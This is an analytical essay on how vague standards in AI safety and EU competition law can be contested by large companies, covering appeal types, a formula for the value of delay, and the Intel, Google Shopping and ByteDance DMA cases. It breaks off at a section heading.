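# Vague legal standards in AI safety law and how large developers can litigate them

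## Vague legal terms, rights of appeal and the value of delay

AI safety laws require developers to limit the harm their systems could do. The newest laws focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which only a few companies can afford to build. Legislators often require these companies to take "reasonable", "proportionate", "adequate" or "state of the art" precautions, and leave regulators and courts to decide later which precautions qualify. A large developer can dispute the meaning of these terms with the regulator and then in court. During the dispute, it may be able to delay paying a fine or continue the conduct the regulator objected to.

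Suppose a legislature wants developers to report dangerous malfunctions. It can require them to report "within 72 hours" or "without unreasonable delay". The 72-hour deadline is a rule, because the legislature fixes its content in advance, while "without unreasonable delay" is a standard, because somebody decides its content later, when applying it to a case. A developer that reports after 80 hours has broken the rule, and its lawyers have few arguments. Under the standard, they can argue that the engineers needed three days to understand what had gone wrong, that competitors take a week, or that a hasty report would have misled the authorities.

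SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, at one stage combined a numerical rule and a vague standard in a single definition. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It also covered any model whose developer had used enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform about as well as a 10^26-operation model of 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the second test was added because algorithms improve, so a fixed number of operations catches fewer and fewer of the capable models. But a developer can count operations, and even estimate them before training starts, while a reasonable expectation can't be counted. The final text of the bill dropped the expectation test and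 added a cost floor of $100 million, but it still included a standard, because the cost was to be based on market prices "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for writing vague standards into law. Vague wording helps a bill pass, because each legislator can vote for the reading they prefer, and it leaves room to adapt when circumstances change. The paper adds that broad standards cost more to interpret and are harder to enforce, a trade-off that the legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed in economic terms. When a law's scope is unclear, some companies will do more than it requires out of caution, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, while others will mistakenly do too little and be penalised.

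### Open texture

Even "within 72 hours" needs some interpreting. The clock might start when monitoring software raises an alarm, or only when an engineer understands what the alarm meant. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) called this property of legal language open texture, meaning that a general term has clear cases but leaves others undecided. His example was a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. A motor-car is clearly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and aeroplanes share only some of its features, and the word alone does not settle whether the rule bans them.

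Hart did not think better drafting could remove this problem. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. In his example, the people who banned vehicles for the sake of peace and quiet had weighed quiet against the use of cars and buses, but not against children playing with an electric toy car. Whoever applies the rule to the toy car has to do that weighing for the first time, and Hart held that they are in effect making a choice, though not necessarily an arbitrary one.

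The example comes from Hart's 1958 debate with the legal theorist Lon Fuller, which *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) retraces. Fuller asked whether the rule would stop a group of patriots from mounting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. If he was right, a lawyer can argue from a rule's purpose even where its words look plain. The lawyer still has much more room to argue under a standard, where purpose and circumstances make up most of the question.

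Hart described two ways in which legislators deal with activities that vary too much for a fixed rule. They may set a general aim, such as a "safe system" of work, and have an expert agency turn it into specific regulations for each industry, with no penalties until the agency has done so. The final text of SB 1047 took this approach to a small extent, since a state agency was to set the computing threshold from 2027. Legislators may instead rely on common judgments of what is reasonable, as in Hart's main example, the duty of care in negligence law. People must then meet a standard before any official has defined it, and may learn only afterwards, from a court, what it required. Under a duty of that kind, neither the developer nor the regulator has an authoritative answer about what the duty requires until somebody has litigated a case to the end.

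The favourite words of AI safety law are open in different ways, and each invites a different kind of evidence.

To decide whether a developer acted reasonably, a court compares its conduct with what a careful developer would have done in its place. According to Hart, the standard of reasonable care is meant to secure precautions that avert substantial harm without sacrificing too much of other respectable interests. A company accused of careless testing will therefore bring evidence of what it knew at the time, what its competitors did, and what more testing would have cost.

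Under the legal principle of proportionality, a measure must go no further than its aim justifies. Whether a measure is "proportionate" therefore depends on how large the risk is and whether a lighter measure would have reduced it just as much. Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so there is no agreed estimate of the risk to weigh a measure against. Both sides can also use the word, since a regulator can complain that a company did too little for the size of the risk, and the company can reply that the regulator demands too much.

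The technical standard that "state of the art" refers to changes over time. A testing method that was the best available in March may be out of date by October, even though neither the law nor the developer's practice has changed. The parties can dispute which date applies, and whether the phrase means the best method in any laboratory or the best one in general use. SB 1047, as drafted in May 2024, used models of 2024 as the point of comparison, but the comparison depended on whatever benchmarks people commonly used for "state-of-the-art foundation models", and those change. The leading developers also largely create the state of the art, so the best evidence of it is in the files of the companies under investigation.

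Courts in the United States can strike down a law for being too unclear, under the void-for-vagueness doctrine. Most vague terms survive, however, and much of their application is clear. Hart noted that even very general standards have plain cases at the extremes. A developer that released a frontier model with no safety testing, for example, would struggle to call that reasonable. Such plain cases seldom reach a judge. Schauer recalls that the American jurist Karl Llewellyn said litigated cases are to the mass of ordinary disputes as "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" is to normal life. People who study vague terms through court rulings see the hard cases but not the companies that complied quietly, so they tend to overestimate how uncertain the law is from day to day.

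### What a court can do with a regulator's decision

Suppose a regulator finds a developer's safety testing unreasonable, orders more testing and fines the company $100 million. The kind of review the legislature has provided determines how much of the decision the company can reopen.

The widest right of appeal is a merits appeal, in which the court or tribunal decides afresh whether the regulator was right, including whether the testing was reasonable. The company can call its own engineers and outside experts, challenge the regulator's experts on the science and, where the tribunal's procedure allows it, bring evidence that the regulator never saw. A vague standard helps a company most in this kind of appeal, because it can reopen every fact that bears on reasonableness.

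Judicial review is narrower, because the judge checks only whether the regulator acted lawfully, rationally and fairly. The company can show that officials misread the statute, ignored something they had to consider or refused it a proper hearing, but it must rely mainly on the documents the regulator had at the time. Producing a better expert is unlikely to help, because the decision stands if two sensible regulators could have disagreed about the testing. A company that wins often gets only a new decision, which may be no better for it, though the process adds further delay.

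The meaning of a statutory word, as opposed to its application to the facts, is a question of law, and judges may decide it for themselves even in a narrow review. American courts used to accept a regulator's reasonable reading of an unclear federal statute, a practice known as Chevron deference, until the Supreme Court ended it in 2024. Since then, a lawsuit has looked more promising for a company that dislikes a federal agency's reading of a vague term.

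When a company challenges a European Commission decision, the EU courts review the decision's legality. They check whether the evidence is accurate and strong enough to support the Commission's conclusions, and they can annul the decision but not write a new one. Where EU legislation grants it, they also have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the penalty only, which lets them cancel, reduce or increase the fine on their own assessment. When contesting the fine, the company can rely on facts that the decision left out, such as those about how long the infringement lasted or how far the company cooperated. However, a company that asks the judges to reconsider its fine may end up with a larger one.

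A stay suspends a decision or a law while a case is pending, without settling who is right. A court can order one, or the parties can agree to it. In the EU, a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so the company has to apply for a suspension. European and American courts then ask, roughly, whether the company has a serious case and whether waiting for judgment would cause it harm that money could not repair, and they weigh that against the interests of everyone else. The evidence therefore concerns what the company would lose by complying for the next few years. Fines and orders can be treated differently at this stage, which greatly affects the value of delay. Under the UK's Competition Act 1998, an appeal against a fine automatically suspends the fine, while the rest of the decision stays in force.

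### Repeat players

Everyone has rights of appeal, but some parties benefit more from them. Legal sociologist Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) divides litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who go often. A divorcing spouse is a one-shotter and an insurance company is a repeat player. A pure repeat player expects more cases of the same kind, has little at stake in any one of them and has the resources to plan for the long run.

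The repeat player has litigated before, so it can keep the right records and draft the right contracts before a dispute begins. It has specialists at hand and knows the court staff, and each new case costs it less to start. Its reputation for fighting makes its threats in a negotiation believable, and it can accept losing some cases as long as it does well over the series.

For vague laws, a repeat player's most important advantage is what Galanter called playing for rules. A one-shotter wants to win the case, while a repeat player also cares how the judgment will affect later cases and may give up money now for a better precedent. It settles disputes that look likely to produce a bad ruling and fights those with favourable facts, so precedent tilts its way over the years. Galanter took an example from a study of American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under the Good Faith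 Act. A manufacturer could sensibly spend $40,000 on lawyers' time in a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a favourable interpretation of the statute. Such an interpretation is worth most when an AI safety law is new and no court has yet decided what "reasonable" means in it, because the first ruling may shape every later case.

Galanter's argument fits a developer's dispute with a regulator less well than one with an injured user or a small public body bringing its first case under a new law. He presented the argument as speculative, and his table of litigants lists regulatory agencies and the firms they regulate under disputes where both sides are repeat players. Regulators can also choose their cases. He cites figures showing that the US federal government took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of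 theirs. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (2024) reviews later research on American courts, which has generally found governments more successful than businesses, and businesses more successful than individuals. A frontier developer can also have far more at stake in a single case, such as an order to withdraw its main model, than an insurer has in one of thousands of claims.

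The leading developers clearly have money. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). A source told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Its rival Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of about $81 billion as of October 31 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). In November, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from investors (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

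These revenue figures are run rates, which project a short recent period over twelve months. When a company is growing this fast, its run rate can be much higher than the revenue it has already earned. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). High revenue also doesn't guarantee a profit, and Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. Even so, cost alone will not keep a company of this size out of court, since a $20 million lawsuit would use up about three and a half hours of OpenAI's revenue at the November rate.

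### What delay is worth

A simple formula shows when litigation pays. Let F be the fine, p the chance that the company loses and has to pay it, T the number of years until the final ruling and L the legal costs. Let r be the yearly interest rate that the company can earn on its money. If it pays now, it spends F. If it litigates, it spends L on lawyers and, with probability p, pays F at the end. A payment T years away costs less in today's money, because the company can invest the sum in the meantime, so the formula divides it by (1 + r)^T. The gain from litigating instead of paying is

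F − pF/(1 + r)^T − L.

If a stay also suspends the duty itself, the company keeps whatever the contested conduct earns. Call that g a year, and add gT.

Suppose a company faces a $100 million fine and has an 80% chance of losing in court. Litigation would take four years and cost $20 million, and the interest rate is 5%. The expected payment is $80 million, which is worth about $66 million today. With legal costs, the total is about $86 million, so litigating saves the company about $14 million on average compared with paying the fine immediately. The one-in-five chance of escaping the fine is worth $20 million, which only covers the legal costs, so the $14 million gain comes entirely from paying late. On these numbers, litigation saves money unless the chance of losing is above 97%.

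| Situation (fine $100m, four years, legal costs $20m) | Gain from litigating |
|---|---|
| 80% chance of losing, no interest on the fine, no stay | about $14m |
| 80% chance of losing, 5% interest on the fine, no stay | $0 |
| 80% chance of losing, no interest, duty stayed, conduct earns $50m a year | about $214m |
| 80% chance of losing, 5% interest, duty stayed, conduct earns $50m a year | $200m |
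| Certain to lose, no interest, no stay | about −$2m |
| Certain to lose, no interest, duty stayed, conduct earns $50m a year | about $198m |

Charging interest is a simple way to remove the financial advantage of paying a fine late, but it works only if the rate keeps up with what the company can earn elsewhere. If the law adds 5% a year to an unpaid fine, a company that earns 5% on its money gains nothing by waiting. A fast-growing developer may well think it can earn more.

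Interest on the fine does very little to reduce the value of a stay. If the duty is suspended and the conduct earns $50 million a year, the company gains about $214 million, and interest offsets only $14 million of that. (The formula counts yearly earnings at face value. With discounting, the total is closer to $191 million.) A company that is certain to lose still gains about $198 million, and it would profit from a stay if the conduct earned more than about $600,000 a year.

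Where penalties are low, a developer that litigates probably wants a stay, or an interpretation of the statute that it can accept for years, since it would not spend $20 million on lawyers to avoid a $1 million fine. Time is also worth more in this industry than in most. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and four years later its revenue was running at $50 billion a year. A ruling that takes four years may concern a model that nobody still uses.

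The formula omits several drawbacks of litigation. A developer can lose customers and staff during a long public fight over safety. Executives and engineers have to spend time giving evidence, and internal documents may become public. A defeat can set a precedent that hurts the company in later cases or help private claimants to sue, and an EU court may raise the fine. The formula also omits some benefits of litigation. A company that wins can continue the contested conduct permanently and may recover part of its legal costs. The formula excludes the harm to the public while a duty is suspended because the company does not bear it.

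The formula also leaves out sincere disagreement. Companies sometimes go to court because they believe the regulator has misread the law, and with a term like "proportionate" they may have good grounds. The formula gives the same result for a developer that is convinced it is right and for one that only wants delay, so a profitable appeal is poor evidence of bad faith.

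## Intel and Google Shopping in the EU competition courts

European competition law has relied on a vague standard since 1957, and large technology companies have spent decades contesting it. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "any abuse by one or more undertakings of a dominant position" in the EU's internal market, where the abuse may affect trade between member states. An undertaking is roughly a business. The treaty does not define "abuse" or "dominant position".

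The EU's ban on abuse of dominance lists four examples: imposing unfair prices or trading conditions, limiting production or technical development to the harm of consumers, treating equivalent customers differently, and making customers accept unrelated obligations. These help only a little, because "unfair" is no clearer than "abuse", and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in 1973 that the list is not complete. A company may lawfully be dominant and compete hard. The court's case law requires it to keep to "competition on the merits", but regulators and courts still have to decide which methods qualify. Low prices, for example, are an intended result of competition, but they can also drive a smaller rival out of business.

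The European Commission investigates suspected abuses, decides whether a company has broken the law and sets the fine. The company can challenge the decision in the General Court, and the losing side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

### Intel's rebates

In the 2000s Intel and its rival AMD were almost the only makers of x86 processors, the chips in most personal computers, and Intel had around 70% of the market or more. AMD complained to the European Commission in October 2000 and again in November 2003 (General Court of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court*, 2022). The Commission began investigating the second complaint in May 2004, inspected Intel's offices in July 2005 and sent the company formal objections in July 2007.

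Intel went to court before the Commission had issued a decision. Instead of answering a further set of objections by the October 2008 deadline, it sued for more time and for documents from its American litigation with AMD. It also asked the General Court to suspend the Commission's procedure in the meantime. The court's president refused in January 2009, and Intel dropped the lawsuit a week later.

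On 13 May 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, more than a quarter of its 2008 profit, for two kinds of conduct. First, Intel had given rebates to the computer makers Dell, HP, NEC and Lenovo on condition that they bought all or most of certain processors from Intel, and had paid the retailer Media-Saturn to sell only computers with Intel chips. HP, for instance, had to buy at least 95% of the processors for its corporate desktops from Intel. Second, Intel had paid HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay, cancel or restrict particular products containing AMD chips. The Commission called these payments "naked restrictions".

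In Hart's terms, the naked restrictions were a clear case of abuse, since paying a customer to keep a rival's product off the market has no obvious benefit for anyone but the payer. Rebates are much harder to classify because they also lower the customer's price. The finding on naked restrictions survived every ruling, but Intel eventually defeated the finding on rebates.

### The as-efficient-competitor test

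A loyalty rebate can exclude a rival because a large customer usually cannot switch all of its purchases. Computer makers needed some Intel chips whatever AMD charged, partly because of Intel's brand. The contestable share is the part of demand that a customer is willing and able to move to another supplier. A rival can compete only for that share, but it has to compensate the customer for losing Intel's rebate on everything else. The as-efficient-competitor test assesses whether a company with Intel's costs could afford to do so.

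Suppose a computer maker needs 100 chips. Intel's list price is $100 per chip, and it gives a 10% rebate on every chip if the customer buys all 100 from Intel, for a total of $9,000. If the customer bought 40 chips from a rival instead, it would lose the rebate and pay Intel $6,000 for the other 60. The rival could therefore charge at most $3,000 for its 40 chips, or $75 each. An efficient rival that can make a chip for $70 could still compete.

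If the customer could move only 20 chips, it would owe Intel $8,000 for the other 80. The rival could then charge at most $1,000 for its 20 chips, or $50 each, and would lose $20 on every sale. With list price P, rebate rate d and contestable share s, the highest price the rival can charge is

P(1 − d/s).

| Contestable share | Highest price the rival can charge | Result if a chip costs $70 to make |
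|---|---|---|
| 40% | $75 | Rival can compete |
| 35% | about $71 | Rival can just compete |
| 30% | about $67 | Rival loses money |
| 20% | $50 | Rival loses money |

On these numbers, the result changes when the contestable share falls below a third. That share is an estimate of what a customer would have done in circumstances that never arose, so one competent economist could easily put it at 30% and another at 35%. The size of the rebate is also open to dispute. If only eight of the ten percentage points depended on exclusivity, the customer would keep the other two after splitting its order and pay Intel $98 a chip. A rival with a contestable share of 30% could then charge about $71 and barely stay in business. Each estimate may also change from one quarter to the next, and the Commission had accused Intel of conduct lasting more than five years.

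Once the legality of a rebate depends on such a calculation, lawyers can contest what counts as "abuse" by disputing the numbers. A developer could challenge an AI regulator in the same way if the regulator used a quantitative risk estimate to show that the developer's precautions were unreasonable.

### How the meaning of abuse changed during the case

Intel challenged the decision in July 2009. The General Court dismissed the whole case in June 2014, holding that rebates a dominant company gives in return for exclusivity are abusive by their nature, so judges did not need to study the circumstances or the Commission's economics. The ruling turned part of a vague standard into something close to a rule. If it had survived, later companies would have had much less to argue about.

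The Court of Justice set the judgment aside in September 2017. It treated loyalty rebates as presumed harmful, but allowed a company to contest that presumption with evidence. If the company does so during the investigation, the Commission has to analyse whether the rebates could have excluded competitors. In its 2009 decision, the Commission had said it did not need the as-efficient-competitor test. It still ran the test at length, and the result played an important part in its assessment. The General Court therefore had to consider Intel's criticisms of the test, and the case went back for a second hearing.

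In January 2022 the General Court annulled the findings on rebates and the entire fine. It explained why in a press release, *The General Court annuls in part the Commission decision imposing a fine* (2022), which lists a problem for each of the five companies that had received rebates or payments:

- For Dell, Intel's evidence cast doubt on the Commission's estimate of the contestable share.
- For HP, the Commission had not shown that the rebates could exclude a rival throughout the period of the alleged infringement.
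- For NEC, it had miscalculated the value of the conditional rebates, and had applied results from a single quarter to about three years without adequate support.
- For Lenovo, it had made errors in putting a value on benefits that Intel gave in forms other than cash.
- For Media-Saturn, it had applied the single-quarter result from the NEC analysis to a period of five years, and had not explained why.

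The Commission had also failed to consider properly how much of the market the rebates covered and how long they lasted.

The burden of proof helped Intel a great deal. Companies accused of breaking competition law are presumed innocent, so the Commission had to prove the abuse, and any remaining doubt counted in Intel's favour. Intel only had to show that the Commission's estimates were unreliable, not that its rebates were harmless or that its own estimate of the contestable share was right.

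The Commission lost its appeal in October 2024, as the Court of Justice announced in *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court* (2024). According to Mondaq's *Happy 24th Birthday*, the ruling requires the Commission to show that loyalty rebates had actual or potential anticompetitive effects on equally efficient competitors. The ruling clarified the method, but it is less clear how the law will apply to the next company, whose customers, costs and contestable share will all be different. The Commission had still not issued its planned guidelines on Article 102 more than a year later, when the law firm Paul, Weiss published *EU Court Reduces Intel’s Fine for Naked Restrictions in CPU Market*.

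### The second fine and the interest

Intel had not challenged the part of the 2022 judgment that upheld the finding on naked restrictions, so that finding was final. In September 2023 the Commission fined Intel €376 million for those restrictions alone. Intel sued again, arguing among other things that the fine was disproportionate.

Under EU law, a fine depends on the gravity and duration of the infringement, which are also vague terms. The Commission used its published guidelines to calculate Intel's fine. It took 4% of Intel's relevant European sales in 2006 and multiplied the result by 3.16 for the length of the infringement. Intel objected that the restrictions had affected only three notebook models, which made up 8.2% of the units in question.

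*Judgment of the General Court* (2025) held that the Commission had applied its guidelines correctly and that Intel's €376 million fine was lawful and proportionate, but still cut the fine by 37%, to about €237 million. The guidelines do not bind the judges when they use their unlimited jurisdiction, and the judges thought the fine should better reflect the modest number of computers and the 12-month gap between Intel's payments to HP and those to Lenovo. A company can therefore lose every argument about legality and still save money, €139 million in this case, by asking the judges for a more suitable figure. The Commission had warned that the judges might raise the fine instead.

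Intel also asked for a lower fine because the proceedings had taken so long. The court refused, and said that a company harmed by excessive delay should sue for damages. In its report for the quarter ending in June 2026, Intel (2026) stated that it had appealed to the Court of Justice in February 2026. It had set aside $308 million for the fine, including interest.

The annulment of the first fine led to a separate dispute over interest. Intel had paid the €1.06 billion in 2009 and got it back in February 2022. The Commission added €38 million in interest, and Intel sued for another €593 million. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Intel Seeks $624 Mln in Interest from EU after Antitrust Fine Win* reports that Intel started from the European Central Bank's refinancing rate of 1.25% and claimed a higher rate from August 2009. The total claim comes to just under 5% a year over twelve and a half years. *Intel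 gets EUR515 million from EU Commission over annulled fine interest* (Crofts, 2025) reports that the Commission paid €515 million to settle and Intel withdrew two lawsuits.

The EU therefore paid about €553 million in interest, more than twice the fine that Intel is still contesting. The interest compensated Intel for the years it could not use its money. But a regulator that collects a large fine under a vague standard takes on a financial risk that grows every year the case continues.

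### Google Shopping

The Commission opened its investigation of Google in November 2010, a year after the British price-comparison site Foundem complained. Google showed its own comparison service in boxes with pictures at or near the top of its search results, while its ranking algorithms pushed competing comparison sites down. The Commission later calculated that even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, on page four. None of the four examples of abuse in Article 102 clearly describes a search engine that favours its own service.

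The Commission first tried to settle. Google offered three sets of changes to how it displayed competitors, but the complainants criticized them and the Commission rejected the last offer in 2014. It sent formal objections in April 2015. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to treat competing services equally or face further penalties of up to 5% of its parent company's average daily turnover.

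Google challenged the decision in September 2017. It argued that it had improved its search results for users, which is competition on the merits, and that the Commission was in effect ordering it to give competitors access to its results page. Under earlier case law, a dominant company has to share a facility only in narrow circumstances, for example where competitors cannot do without it. The General Court rejected these arguments in November 2021. It annulled a finding about the separate market for general search but left the fine unchanged.

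Google had also argued that the Commission should have applied the as-efficient-competitor test. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024, holding that the Commission does not have to use the test in every case and that the test could hardly have produced reliable results in this one. The Commission had relied instead on evidence about search rankings, clicks and lost traffic, so Google had fewer economic estimates to attack than Intel had. The comparison is limited, however, because a price-based test suits rebates much better than search rankings.

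In the final ruling, the Court of Justice said that self-preferencing, when a company favours its own products, is not necessarily an abuse by a dominant company and depends on the circumstances. The circumstances that made it an abuse in Google's case included its very large share of search traffic and its different treatment of competitors on its results page. A company with another kind of product can still argue that its own case is different. By then, the EU had adopted the Digital Markets Act, partly because cases like this one took so long.

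Google gained financially from the delay even though it lost. It provided a bank guarantee instead of paying the fine during its appeal, as EU rules allow. The unpaid fine accrued interest at 1.5 percentage points above the central bank's rate, which was zero in June 2017. If Google could earn 5% a year on its money, paying seven years late at 1.5% simple interest reduced the cost of the fine by about €520 million in 2017 terms, before legal costs and bank charges. By comparison, the EU paid Intel roughly 4% a year on the fine it had to return.

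A successful appeal would also have weakened competitors' claims for damages. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay two German price-comparison companies a total of about €570 million, and Google said it would appeal.

### Investigation time and court time

Google Shopping took almost 14 years from the opening of the investigation to the final ruling, and the regulator won. The Intel case is still open 26 years after AMD's first complaint. In each case, much of the time passed before the company could appeal.

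| | Intel | Google Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 8 years 7 months from AMD's first complaint, or 5 years from the start of the main inquiry | 6 years 7 months |
| Courts, up to the final ruling on the original decision | 15 years 3 months | 7 years |
| Later litigation | Challenge to the 2023 fine, still pending in mid-2026 | Damages claims by competitors |
| Period of the contested conduct | October 2002 to December 2007 | January 2008 to September 2017 |

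Intel and Google both continued the contested conduct while they were under investigation. All the practices for which the Commission fined Intel began after AMD's first complaint, and some continued for more than three years after the main inquiry started. Google extended its practices to more European countries during the investigation and kept them in place throughout the settlement talks.

The court proceedings had much less effect on conduct. Intel's contested practices had ended 17 months before the 2009 decision, in which the Commission ordered the company not to repeat them. That order stayed in force during the litigation, so for more than twelve years, until the 2022 judgment, it forbade rebates that the Commission had not properly proved to be abusive. Google did not ask for a stay. It changed its results page in September 2017 and let competing comparison services bid for places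 in the shopping boxes. Competitors complained that they recovered little traffic, and the dispute shifted to whether Google had changed enough.

The investigations therefore harmed competitors more than the appeals did. AMD settled its disputes with Intel for $1.25 billion in November 2009, six months after the decision, and withdrew from the court case within days. Small comparison sites had no similar settlement, and a favourable ruling in 2024 could not bring back customers they had lost ten years earlier. A stay would have made the appeals much more harmful, because Google could have continued the conduct for another seven years.

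### The case for allowing such appeals

The Intel case is also the best argument for letting companies appeal. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion partly on the basis of a calculation for a single quarter, which it applied to years of conduct without proper support. A regulator that imposes such a large penalty should have to prove its case, and the company needs a way to challenge the decision. A single appeal would not have been enough, because if Intel had accepted its defeat in 2014, the fine would have stood and no court would have examined its criticisms of the test. The 2022 judgment found only that the Commission had failed to prove the rebates could exclude an efficient competitor, not that they were harmless.

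Like Intel, the chipmaker Qualcomm and Google have overturned large fines under Article 102. Competition Intelligence's *Court of Justice dismisses European Commission’s appeal against General Court’s judgment* (2024) discusses Qualcomm's successful challenge and the annulment of a €1.49 billion fine against Google in a case separate from Google Shopping. Wealthy companies also lose in these courts. Google lost the Shopping case, and in July 2026 the Court of Justice upheld a €4.1 billion fine against it in another case, as Euronews' *EU Court of Justice upholds Google’s record €4.1 billion fine* (2026) reports.

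Intel did not cause all of the delay. The General Court took nearly five years to give its first judgment, and it had to hear the case again because it had not examined Intel's main economic arguments. That error accounts for most of the seven and a half years between the 2014 and 2022 rulings. The Commission's unsuccessful appeal added another two and a half years. If the judges had examined the economic evidence properly the first time, the proceedings could have been much shorter without taking away any of Intel's rights.

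## The EU and UK digital markets laws written to shorten litigation

By the time Google lost its final Shopping appeal in September 2024, the EU and UK had both passed laws meant to shorten such cases. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in September 2022, reduces what the regulator has to prove. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 still requires the regulator to prove a good deal, but limits how much of its decision a company can reopen on appeal. Companies have repeatedly challenged the EU regulator's decisions, but neither Apple nor Google appealed against being brought under the UK regime.

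### Size thresholds and listed obligations

In an Article 102 case, the Commission has to define a market and show that the company dominates it and has abused that dominance. The DMA skips those steps for "gatekeepers", the companies that run "core platform services" (such as app stores, search engines, social networks and messaging services) that other businesses need to reach customers.

The definition of a gatekeeper is as vague as anything in competition law, but the DMA attaches figures to each part of it. A company that reaches the figures is presumptively a gatekeeper. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) sets them out:

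| Requirement | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
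| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Those user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

A company that reaches the figures has to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but only exceptionally, and its arguments must "manifestly call into question" the presumption. If they don't, the Commission may reject them without opening an investigation. Arguments about where the market begins and ends, or about the efficiency of the company's conduct, do not count. Rebuttal sometimes works. Apple persuaded the Commission to investigate whether its messaging service, iMessage, was an important gateway, and five months later the Commission decided not to designate the service.

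A designated company has six months to comply with roughly twenty obligations. The obligations bind it regardless of how its conduct affects competition, so the as-efficient-competitor test does not apply.

Some obligations are close to rules. Under Article 5(4), a gatekeeper must allow businesses, "free of charge, to communicate and promote offers" to customers they gained through its platform. A music app can therefore tell its iPhone users that a subscription costs less on its own website. Other obligations depend on a standard. Article 6(7) requires "effective interoperability" with the hardware and software features that the gatekeeper's own products use. If Apple's headphones connect to an iPhone in one second and a competitor's take three, the two sides can dispute whether the competitor's interoperability is effective. The same article lets the gatekeeper take "strictly necessary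 and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system, so it can also argue that a restriction meets that test.

Article 8 adds a standard to every obligation, including the precise ones, by requiring the gatekeeper's measures to be "effective in achieving the objectives" of the DMA and of the obligation concerned. To limit the resulting uncertainty, the Commission can issue a decision specifying what a particular company must do. Unlike the expert agency in Hart's account, the Commission can fine a gatekeeper without first issuing such a decision.

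### ByteDance's challenge

The Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, on 5 September 2023, nine weeks after the company submitted its notification. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance had told the Commission that it did not meet the three-year test, but in court it disputed none of the figures.

It argued instead that the figures were misleading. It said that its market value came mostly from China and that its turnover in the EU was low. It also said that TikTok had no wider ecosystem to lock users in, and that many of them also used competing apps. Finally, it called itself a challenger whose success Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had copied with Reels and Shorts. The General Court rejected all of these arguments, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024) explains. ByteDance's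 high market value and many European users showed that it had the means to profit from those users, even if it had not yet done so. TikTok may have been a challenger in 2018, but it had quickly grown to half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU despite the imitations.

The judgment came eight months after ByteDance sued. The company had itself asked for an expedited procedure and offered to drop some of its arguments to get one. It had also asked the court to suspend the designation in the meantime, arguing that it would otherwise have to reveal sensitive information about how TikTok profiles its users. The court's president refused in February 2024, a month before the obligations took effect, so ByteDance had nothing to gain from a slow case.

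The appeal has gone more slowly. ByteDance took the case to the Court of Justice in 2024, and fifteen judges heard it in May 2026. ByteDance's lawyer told them that 70% to 80% of TikTok users also use other platforms (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups of users may still depend on TikTok. Courthouse News reported that Commission lawyers also said the law was meant to catch fast-growing platforms before it was too late. The court has not yet ruled.

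Much of the appeal concerns when a company's arguments "manifestly" call the DMA's figures into question. Those figures replaced the argument about what "dominant" means, but somebody still had to decide what "manifestly" requires. ByteDance wanted doubts to be enough, but the General Court required a "high degree of plausibility". On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the judges but does not bind them, proposed keeping that test and dismissing the parts of the appeal he had been asked to consider. He wrote that a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling", and that the Commission has to open an investigation if they are.

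In *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (2026), the competition law scholar Thibault Schrepel objects to what companies lose under this approach. Schrepel points out that in an Article 102 case, the Commission carries the burden of proof, has to analyse the company's evidence and may face new evidence in court. On Biondi's reading of the DMA, the company carries the burden and must submit all its evidence with its notification. Schrepel searched 1,061 competition judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance ruling.

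Intel could not have won under such conditions. But it was contesting a fine for breaking the law, and a company can be designated without being accused of breaking any law. Putting the burden on the company is easier to defend when the result is a set of duties rather than a penalty. Schrepel's complaint has more force if, as he argues, the duties and the fines that follow are in substance competition law.

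### What there is to count

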